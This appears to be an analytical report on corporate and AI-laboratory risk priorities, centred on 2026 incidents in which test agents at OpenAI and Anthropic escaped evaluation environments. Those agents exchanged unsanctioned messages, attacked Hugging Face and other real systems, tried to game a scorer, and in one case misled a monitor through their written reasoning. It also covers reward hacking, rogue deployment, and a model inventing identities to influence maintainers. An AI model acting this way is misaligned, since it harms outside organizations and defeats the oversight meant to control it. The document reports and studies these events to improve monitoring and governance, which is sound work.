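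Later surveys asked different questions. The accounting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 business leaders in February and March 2026. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that 75% said their boards had approved major AI investments, while 48% said their boards had set no expectations for AI governance. In IBM's October results, 98% of executives had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Boards may not have changed that much in about six months, because a board can put a director in charge of AI risk without telling anyone what it expects.

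Priorities also seem to have shifted from speed toward governance, as one would expect if the July incident had alarmed companies, but the surveys don't show whether it had any effect. In EY's March poll, 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting. In November, *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 decision-makers. Of these, 45% put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, and 26% put deploying AI as quickly as possible among theirs. However, the first group worked in technology, while the second came from seven sectors, including healthcare and manufacturing. Many careful managers would also reject vetting that a pollster called "exhaustive". The Forum could help by repeating its questions in its next edition.

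### Awareness or action

Companies seem to fall short mainly in acting on the risks of their own AI. Vanson Bourne found that 87% of its respondents thought their organization needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Among those whose companies had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told the researchers that they had uploaded company information to an AI app while fully understanding the security implications. More warnings would probably not change that manager's behavior, but a good approved tool might.

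Controls also take time. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, in which 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. IBM asked executives what they do when the business wants to deploy AI before governance is ready. A third said they delay the deployment, and 56% said they go ahead within agreed risk limits. Going ahead can be sensible if someone enforces the limits. The 47% in EY's survey who knew their company had bypassed its own process are stronger evidence of a problem, because those companies had already decided the process was worth having.

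Companies do lack knowledge of their own AI systems. An executive can know that agents are risky without knowing how many the company runs or what they can access. Formal reviews seem to help. Neely reports that 92% of companies that did a formal assurance review of their AI deployments found problems, and that the reviews changed deployment decisions. EY sells assurance, so it has an interest in this result, and the companies that ordered reviews may have had the most reason to expect trouble. Still, the result suggests that companies can easily find many problems if they look.

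Better controls may reduce expected loss less than they seem to. EY and Oxford Economics found that only 6% of organizations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect their errors and recover from them. Among organizations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action, 77% of this better-equipped group said they had stopped every such action from taking effect, compared with 62% of the rest. But 54% of the better-equipped group were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. A company that uses its safer agents for riskier work may end up with much the same expected loss, though the gains from that work may justify it.

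Companies are slow to act on outside AI threats too, so a gap between worry and action on their own AI doesn't prove that outside threats drew attention away from it. In the SANS survey, 95% of leaders believed that attackers were already using AI, but only 16% had shifted to defending against AI-driven threats. The two percentages measure different things, and ordinary defenses may stop many of these attacks. Even so, the pattern is similar enough to the one for companies' own agents to suggest that organizations respond slowly to new risks of either kind.

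One survey result suggests that outside threats have an unusual influence on spending. In a follow-up survey for IBM by the Ponemon Institute, 85% of organizations planned to invest more in security after learning what the most advanced AI could do for attackers, compared with 64% after an actual breach. The psychological explanation predicts this difference, but it could also reflect good planning, since a breach shows what has already gone wrong while a new capability may raise the risk for years. Some of the money may also go towards securing the companies' own agents. A matching question about failures of those agents would help show whether attackers have a special influence on budgets or any alarming news about AI has the same effect.

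## Where AI laboratories looked before and after the July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models it was testing had broken into other organizations' systems without its staff noticing at the time. AI laboratories employ researchers to study how their own models might misbehave, so they should be among the organizations least likely to neglect that danger.

### What the laboratories watched before July

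In 2023 the chief executives of both companies told a US Senate subcommittee that they were committed to preventing AI from escaping human control, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both companies also set up groups to research alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic listed areas where it needed to improve quickly. It wanted to prevent theft and sabotage of its models, dangerous use by customers and inside Anthropic, and harm that the models might cause on their own. Thieves and most misusers are outsiders, but the list also covered the company's own staff and models.

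A roadmap takes little effort to write, and a company can weaken its promises. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The company's actions are better evidence. That same month, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to reward-hack, or earn reward without doing the task properly. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two main reasons for the security work: Mythos was capable enough to attract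 well-resourced attackers, and the company was using so many agents that its older methods of monitoring access were no longer enough.

Anthropic also looked for bad behavior before releasing models. Its system cards, which report how it tested each model, had described Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a March 2026 study of whether its audits of coding agents look different from real use. Such work matters because a model might recognize a test and behave better than usual. The July incidents exposed the opposite problem, in which a model treats the real world as a test.

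METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also let METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, assess the risk from agents inside their companies. For this assessment, a specialist spent three weeks at Anthropic imagining that he was an evil Claude and looking for ways to escape notice, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing, as its *Progress Report* (2026) explains.

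OpenAI had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. They covered most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it considered internal deployment and the training of its most advanced models the highest-risk work, because such work could combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

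All this is strong evidence that laboratories didn't ignore their own models. Much of the detail comes from posts that the two companies wrote after the incidents, when they had good reason to stress how careful they had been. But METR's assessment took place months earlier, and the companies had to give METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies' monitoring stopped at the tests of hacking ability. The evidence doesn't show how they divided their money or their leaders' time between outsiders and their own systems.

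### How OpenAI missed its own agents

The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI said in its August 2026 technical report that it uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It turns off some safeguards during the test, because it can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses. An isolated environment was supposed to keep the test from affecting anyone else.

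The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks seldom gave up. They looked for ways to cheat, exchanged messages that OpenAI had not meant to allow, escaped the isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face for information that might help them pass. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to want to know how the test's automatic scorer worked, and they kept going partly because they wrongly believed it would check how they had found their answers.

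The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI provided the timeline of what its staff knew.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
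|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| June 27 | Probed OpenAI's research network | An alert went off. On-call staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded a shared service until it failed | Staff found a serious compromise, closed the gaps they knew of and restarted the tests |
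| July 8 | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was safe |
| July 19–21 | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests, connect them to Hugging Face and tell the public |

Eight days passed between the start of the break-in and the alert that led OpenAI to discover it. For about three of those days, OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face but treated it as a possible outside threat to its own data.

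The team that saw the messages in late May had information that the leaders of the July 5 response lacked, and those leaders closed the security gaps without realizing that agents were cooperating. This is a structural failure much like the one at Fort Hood, where a local file never reached the people who needed it. But on June 27 the on-call staff knew that agents in a hacking test were using the research network in ways nobody intended, and they let the test continue. They seem to have misjudged the danger, perhaps because they expected to see hacking in a hacking test, but the report doesn't explain their reasoning.

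OpenAI also found that the guardrails in the products it sells would have flagged the behavior. One of these guardrails uses a second model to review an agent's riskier actions before they happen. When OpenAI tried this guardrail on some of the runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. In a separate experiment, models took the same kind of test with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product. This setup could reduce their tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its level under the simpler instructions OpenAI uses to test research models.

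OpenAI couldn't have left its customer filters on during the test, because hacking was the task and the filters would have blocked it. But a monitor that alerts staff can run without stopping a model from attempting the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's late-August monitoring of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had studied the incident by late August, so an earlier version of the monitoring might have done worse. But OpenAI had monitors of this kind in July and wasn't using them on these tests.

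### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that had led to break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access and attacked real systems during the exercise.

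In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Of the three models involved, one kept attacking after concluding that its target was real, one reached the same conclusion but then reversed it, and the newest stopped attacking.

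Anthropic first thought these cases were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It later revised that diagnosis and added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, but found nothing else as severe.

The new diagnosis was that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. Researchers reran the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, and edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had not found misalignment this serious in its checks before release.

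The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that the April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. It added that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident went undetected the longest, for about seven months. Anthropic had all the records it needed throughout that time, but it had usually run automated reviews on only a sample of them.

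### Neglect, error or hindsight

Concern about outside threats contributed to the harm in the July 2026 incidents, but it did not crowd out attention to the laboratories' own AI. Laboratories test hacking ability largely to learn what criminals or spies could do with a model, so without that concern there might have been no such test. During the tests, the models attacked strangers while few people were watching. OpenAI's monitors were watching other OpenAI agents rather than foreign hackers. The company had judged those agents more dangerous than the ones taking tests.

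The laboratories therefore mostly misjudged which of their own systems needed watching. Anthropic acknowledged that a test environment containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". People might also worry less about a test because its purpose is safety. The laboratories' records don't show that anyone thought this way, but it would explain why careful companies left the same gap in monitoring. The gap is hard to blame on a lack of vividness. A model breaking out of its test environment is one of the most familiar frightening stories about AI, yet neither company monitored these tests closely.

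Configuration error explains part of what happened at Anthropic, which believes its incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been sealed as intended. It doesn't explain the OpenAI case, in which agents found previously unknown flaws. A configuration error can still involve neglect, since somebody has to check the configuration, and Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on this one layer of protection. If an environment is wrongly configured once in 1,000 runs and a monitor catches nine out of ten of the resulting problems, one run in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed, compared with one in 1,000 without the monitor.

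Responsibility for the tests was also divided. According to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), Irregular ran the test environments for Anthropic's incidents, for one at Meta and for a separate one involving OpenAI's models. A source told Axios that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how tests with internet access would work (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). This is the same problem an insurer has with its agent, but between two firms under contract. Divided responsibility doesn't explain the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI ran that test itself.

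The evidence for haste is mixed. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after it found a serious compromise, before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing. By the spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms. But a company concerned only with speed wouldn't freeze its training tasks for a month or take 150 engineers off its products. Weak incentives to secure models used only internally may have contributed, but neither company's account shows that anyone knowingly sacrificed safety to save time on these tests.

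All of this looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Only six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500, so an employee who read a few hundred at random would probably have found nothing wrong. Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports experts' estimates that OpenAI probably spent between $4m and $15m on computing to investigate the hack. Suppose a laboratory spends $10m a year on computing for hacking tests, so that monitoring them costs $2m. If an incident cost $15m in total, monitoring would have to lower the yearly chance of one by about 13 percentage points to pay for itself. If delayed research and harm to others raised the total to $100m, a reduction of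 two points would be enough.

In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in every major operating system. Both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had reason to doubt that software would hold a capable model that was trying to get out. Before July, a reasonable person could have thought an escape too unlikely to justify even watching the tests, but that argument was already weak by the spring. Once OpenAI's alert went off on June 27, the case for watching the tests didn't depend on hindsight.

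Anthropic also had a long lapse in its protections against misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon were off for 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If fear of misuse had been drawing attention away from the company's own models, these filters should have been among the last protections left off. In both lapses, Anthropic protected its public products and missed a less visible use of the same models, a pattern that fits them better than the misallocation claim does.

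### Tens of thousands of episodes

After July, the laboratories searched far more of their records. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some models had tried to escape a test environment or avoid a monitor. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, and the total included failed attempts.

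A count of tens of thousands of incidents is hard to interpret because laboratories run so many tests, including some designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. In one set of these tests, where a model could complete its task only by escaping, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The difference between 44 and tens of thousands probably reflects what people count and how hard they look more than any sudden change in the models.

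Some of the cases that emerged were still serious. During testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real software maintainers, but failed. It had not escaped, because the testers had deliberately given it internet access. EDRM warns against confusing an escape with a model that exceeds its instructions, since better isolation prevents only escapes. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents also posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website.

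### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI restricted its research systems as soon as it connected its agents to the attack. It then stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, but smaller training runs and product work continued. Anthropic paused outside parties' hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

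OpenAI had another reason to slow down besides the Hugging Face incident. On August 7 it determined that Astra, a forthcoming model that had taken no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI required closer monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, including outside of training and testing. In this case, the company had reason to take some of the same precautions against outsiders and against its own systems, and there is no sign that concern about one displaced concern about the other.

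The new monitoring was soon tested when, on September 20, an agent in training got around a restriction on its network access. OpenAI reported that its monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and that staff began a review three minutes later and ended the run after two and a half hours. This incident was less serious than the July one and perhaps easier to spot, so the comparison with eight days somewhat overstates the improvement. The response is still good evidence that OpenAI had improved its monitoring in practice as well as its policies.

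Within a week, OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The incidents did not appear to have exposed non-public information. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

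### Why the laboratories changed course

The psychological explanation predicts that a vivid failure will shift attention, and that is roughly what happened. OpenAI changed little about how it monitored its tests after METR's warning about internal agents, the messages staff saw in May, or the alert in June, but the whole company responded after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic also searched its records only after a rival's dramatic failure, although nothing in those records had changed.

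But the break-in was also much better evidence than the earlier signs. METR had found that agents might plausibly act without permission, and the May and June activity had not yet hurt anyone outside OpenAI. In July, agents compromised another company. One such event can justify a large change of mind. Suppose Anthropic had thought there was a 10% chance that laboratories' test environments were generally leaky. The chance of a rival reporting a break-in that year might be 50% if they were leaky and 2% if they weren't. After OpenAI's disclosure, the 10% should rise to about 74%. Searching 141,006 records would then be an obvious step, and finding three break-ins would justify searching further.

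The companies' changes also look more like learning than alarm. OpenAI extended its monitors to the tests they had missed and restarted each part of its work once that part met the new requirements. Anthropic told its contractors to check that every task could be solved, because agents given impossible tasks are more likely to look for workarounds. By late August, companies were debating whether to run some hacking tests on the open internet to make them more realistic, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). An organization that was merely frightened might have stopped hacking tests altogether and lost its best way to find out what its models can do.

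Outside pressure came quickly. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for disclosure three days after OpenAI's announcement, and lawmakers followed. But this pressure can't explain the companies' first steps. OpenAI stopped the tests and began restricting its systems before the public knew that its models were responsible. Anthropic searched for break-ins that nobody outside the company had noticed, and then reported them. Both companies could guess that questions were coming, which may have hurried them, but Anthropic, at least, could have kept quiet.

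The September pause is harder to explain by learning alone. OpenAI said that the latest event was less severe and that its new monitoring had caught it quickly. The pause followed public disclosures about government websites, while lawmakers and experts were pressing the laboratories to slow down. That timing suggests that pressure mattered more than it had in July. But the company's review was also finding more cases than it had known about, which is a good reason to be less confident in its safeguards. There was also pressure against slowing down, as President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

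Whether the change lasts will be better evidence of its cause than how quickly it came. A rule that every test must have a monitor can stay in force after the news coverage ends if the company keeps paying for the computing power. There are reasons to doubt that the change will last. Some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off, according to Mills, and several of the company's safety leaders had left by mid-August. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the first pause a positive sign and argued that laboratories need to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. According to the article, market pressure will affect how long such efforts last.

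The laboratories could also learn too narrow a lesson. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators, said that concentrating on secure test environments is a "losing battle" because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Anthropic's experiments give this some support. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, versus roughly 80% for Mythos 5. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the records of the original incident, the monitor missed it because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

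## What follows for how leaders set priorities

If the insurer's AI agent sends medical records to the wrong customers, the board might order training in AI risk, put someone in charge of the agents or change the managers' bonuses. Training won't help if the managers understood the danger and had reasons to ignore it, and a new bonus formula won't help if nobody knew which files the agent could open. The board should therefore use the minutes and emails from before the failure to choose a remedy. It should also consider the evidence that each remedy works, which is much stronger for some than for others.

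### Correcting for vividness

Warning leaders that vivid threats may mislead them probably won't do much, since warnings didn't improve people's answers in the 1978 study of causes of death. Training can do more. Morewedge and colleagues (2015) found that one session with an instructional computer game reduced several biases by more than 30% immediately and more than 20% two months later. But they didn't test its effect on the availability heuristic, so changing the information that leaders see seems safer.

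A company can start by measuring both kinds of risk on one scale, such as expected loss per year, including harm to customers. The insurer might estimate a 5% chance that deepfake fraud costs it $2m this year and a 20% chance that the agent exposes records, costing it $1m. The expected losses are $100,000 and $200,000. Directors who disagree can then say which figure they think is wrong.

Those probabilities should start from base rates, meaning how often such things have happened to similar companies. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested training that covered base rates, among other things, during a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics. Forecasters randomly assigned to the training, which took less than an hour, were 6–11% more accurate than untrained ones. That gain is modest, but the training costs very little. The gain may be smaller for predictions about AI agents,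 because the record of their failures is short and patchy, whereas a forecaster can look up how often governments fall.

Near-miss reports would add to that record. If the insurer's staff stop the agent 30 times a year just before it does something harmful, and they think they would miss about one such case in 100, they should expect roughly 0.3 failures a year. At $400,000 per failure, the expected loss is $120,000 a year, even if no failure has happened yet.

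People easily mistake a near miss for a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) gave people accounts of a space mission whose manager had made some questionable decisions. Readers rated the manager almost as highly when the mission escaped disaster by luck as when it simply succeeded, and much lower when it failed, although the decisions were the same. A report that ends with "caught before any data left the company" might therefore reassure a board, so it should also cover what would have happened if the employee who caught the problem had been away.

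Security teams often describe attacks step by step, while an internal failure may get only a phrase such as "inappropriate agent behavior". An experiment by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) suggests that this difference affects how likely each seems. They asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who struggled to imagine symptoms such as an inflamed liver thought they were less likely to. So a vague scenario about an agent could make leaders think a failure is less likely than if they had been given no scenario at all.

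The same experiment is a reason not to take probabilities from scenarios, because a well-written scenario raises people's estimates without giving them new evidence. Scenarios are better for finding failures that the risk register has missed. In a "premortem", a team assumes that its plan has already failed and explains why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that this lowered people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than listing the plan's pros and cons did. This helps if the team was overconfident, but lower confidence isn't necessarily more accurate.

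### How lopsided can a budget reasonably be?

Measuring outside AI threats and the organization's own AI on a common scale helps less when most of the figures are guesses. A leader who can't estimate the loss from either can instead work out what would have to be true for the current budget to be right.

In the earlier example, the next dollar averts L/(1+z)² of loss, where L is the untreated loss and z the millions already spent on that risk. A company that splits $5m into $4.5m for outside threats and $0.5m for its own AI has the right split only if the next dollar averts the same loss on both sides:

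L(outside)/5.5² = L(own AI)/1.5²

The ratio of the two losses is then 5.5²/1.5², or about 13. A 90/10 split is right only if, with no spending on either, outside threats would cause about 13 times as much loss as the company's own AI. The same calculation gives the ratio at which other splits would be right.

| Outside threats / own AI ($m) | Share for outside threats | Break-even ratio of untreated losses |
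|---|---|---|
| 2.5 / 2.5 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 3.0 / 2.0 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 3.5 / 1.5 | 70% | 3.2 |
| 4.0 / 1.0 | 80% | 6.3 |
| 4.5 / 0.5 | 90% | 13.4 |
| 5.0 / 0.0 | 100% | 36 or more |

If the security team thinks that untreated losses would be between $10m and $30m from outside threats and between $2m and $10m from the company's own AI, the ratio of outside to internal losses could be anywhere from 1 to 15. Only the most extreme combinations support a 90/10 split of spending in favour of outside threats. The company can move some money towards reducing the risks from its own AI without settling the figures, and stop when it reaches a split whose break-even ratio the team finds believable.

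When estimates are uncertain, leaders should compare average losses instead of typical ones. Suppose outside threats would cost $20m, while the company's own AI would cost $1m, $3m or $14m with equal probability. The middle figure, $3m, gives a ratio of 6.7 and a split of about 80/20, while the average, $6m, gives a ratio of 3.3 and a split of about 70/30. A real chance of a very costly failure can justify substantial spending even if agents usually do little damage.

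The ratio of 13 applies to untreated losses, which companies rarely observe. The losses a company does observe are those that remain after its spending, and the break-even ratio for those is the 3.7 calculated earlier. Applying 13 to observed losses would make a lopsided budget look much harder to defend than it is.

The break-even ratio for a 90/10 split depends less on how well controls work than on the size of the budget. If spending on the company's own AI worked anywhere from half as fast to ten times as fast as in the example, the ratio would stay between about 8 and 15. Highly effective controls achieve more with the first half million dollars, but they leave less for further spending to achieve. With a budget of only $1m, a 90/10 split is right at a ratio of about 3, because a company with little money should concentrate on its largest risk. With $50m, the ratio would have to be about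 59.

### An owner, an inventory and protected hours

If nobody is responsible for checking the company's agents, better estimates may not reach anyone who can use them. The insurer could give each agent one named manager, who approves its permissions and can switch it off. An inventory would record what each agent can open, which of its actions are irreversible, and when someone last removed a permission it didn't need.

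The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. In the experiment with the diagram of car faults, people hardly noticed the causes that the diagram left out, which suggests that adding agents to the list has some value. Nobody seems to have run a trial in which some companies appoint owners for their agents and others don't. The time required is easier to estimate. If the insurer has 40 agents and each quarterly review takes three hours, the reviews need 120 hours a quarter, about 25% of the working time of the one engineer who understands the permissions.

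A separate budget line might not protect that time, just as the FBI's staffing plan didn't keep its agents on white-collar crime. The insurer would do better to reserve the engineer's hours as well as the money, and to compare planned hours with hours worked. A separate line also won't show the protection that shared controls such as logs provide.

Stix and colleagues recommended in 2025 that laboratories have a dedicated team supervise internal deployment, have a separate board oversee its decisions, and give staff different levels of access to the most advanced models according to need. The recommendations draw on how other industries handle dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides before any product reaches the market. At OpenAI, such a team might have connected the messages that some staff saw in May 2026 with the alert in June. But it would have needed authority over hacking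 tests as well as everyday use, which the company might not have thought to give it.

### Making neglect cost more

Liability would change the insurer's decision to launch its agent a month early with broad permissions. If customers could recover all their losses, the insurer would bear $300,000 of expected harm to save $200,000, so it would wait. It would also wait if they recovered only part of their losses, as long as that part was more than about 44%. That share may be hard to reach when most customers never learn that an agent was involved.

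Competition makes liability less effective. If a month's delay also shifts $150,000 of the insurer's profit to a rival, waiting costs $350,000, and even full liability isn't enough to make the insurer wait. A rule requiring both companies to narrow their agents' permissions before launch would work better, because neither could gain customers by skipping that step.

Disclosure can affect behavior without a lawsuit. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) studied an American rule that made some mine owners include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, yet citations and injuries fell compared with mines that the rule didn't cover. Labor productivity fell too. A similar rule for AI agents would need to avoid rewarding companies that seldom check their logs, since they will have fewer incidents to disclose. To help with this, companies could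 also report the share of their agents whose logs somebody reviews.

### Reports on models that stay inside

Customers can't leave a laboratory over a model they have never heard of, so *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that laboratories report regularly to regulators on the risks of internal deployment. The paper considers harm from models that misbehave on their own initiative and from employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with models.

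For both, the report would cover means, motive and opportunity. A model has the means if it is skilled enough to do harm unnoticed. Evidence about its motives would include tests that give it an apparently unwatched chance to misbehave and a log of worrying behavior in ordinary use. Delaney and colleagues want a low bar for adding to that log, much as in near-miss reporting. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how well the company watches it. Delaney and colleagues expect the argument that a model isn't capable enough to do harm to weaken as models improve, and they think arguments about controls are strongest when people regularly try to break the controls.

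A laboratory would have to report on any internal system that is riskier than everything it has released, perhaps because it is more capable or lacks the usual safety filters. If a new model or a serious, unforeseen incident undermined the case that internal deployment was safe, the laboratory would have 14 days to submit an updated case. Otherwise it would report every three months. In each report, the laboratory would give the strongest counterarguments to its conclusions and explain any evidence it omitted. If a rival's model had misbehaved badly, the laboratory would also have to say why it didn't expect the same from its own.

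The proposed reports might have helped before July 2026. OpenAI ran its hacking tests on models with some safeguards off, so a report on its riskiest systems should have described how it monitored those models, and a regulator could have asked why the monitoring didn't cover the tests. But the company might have omitted the tests from its report because it considered them low-risk. The proposal also excludes faults that arise only because a task exceeds a model's abilities, and attacks by outside hackers who have no help from an insider. A regulator therefore couldn't use the reports to judge how a laboratory divides its effort between guarding against outsiders and guarding against its own models.

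Existing law requires much less detail, as Delaney and colleagues' comparison makes clear.

| Rules | What they require about internal use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that evade oversight, and a report every three months or on another reasonable schedule | No minimum standard for the plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | Substantially the same | The same |
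| EU AI Act | Companies must assess and reduce risks from developing and using the most capable general-purpose models | Doesn't say explicitly whether internal use counts |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies must describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models, and guard against insiders and against models that copy themselves out or commit sabotage | Applies only to companies that sign it |

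A laboratory can comply with SB 53 by publishing a weak plan and following it. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1bn of damage. A break-in that exposes another company's data would usually fall far below that threshold. The rules apply to developers of advanced models, so they don't require the insurer to report on its agent.

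### Letting outsiders in

Laboratories have also begun to let outside evaluators work in-house. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information is too sensitive to publish, so evaluators will examine it and share their reasoned conclusions.

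In one early case, readers had to take much of an assessment on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In its pilot with four laboratories earlier that year, METR had reported that redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions noted in the text. The difference may have arisen simply because closer access exposed METR to more trade secrets.

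OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months, partly to find out whether models try to subvert their controls during internal deployment, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes stricter terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks, OpenAI decides on any request for more access, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings, including those withheld from the public, will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

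In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), some researchers said the program fell far short of the "employee-like access" OpenAI had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said no assessor could read the company's internal chat and only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to staff. These limits matter for finding structural failures, because an engineer who knows about a gap may mention it to a colleague but never put it in a report. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

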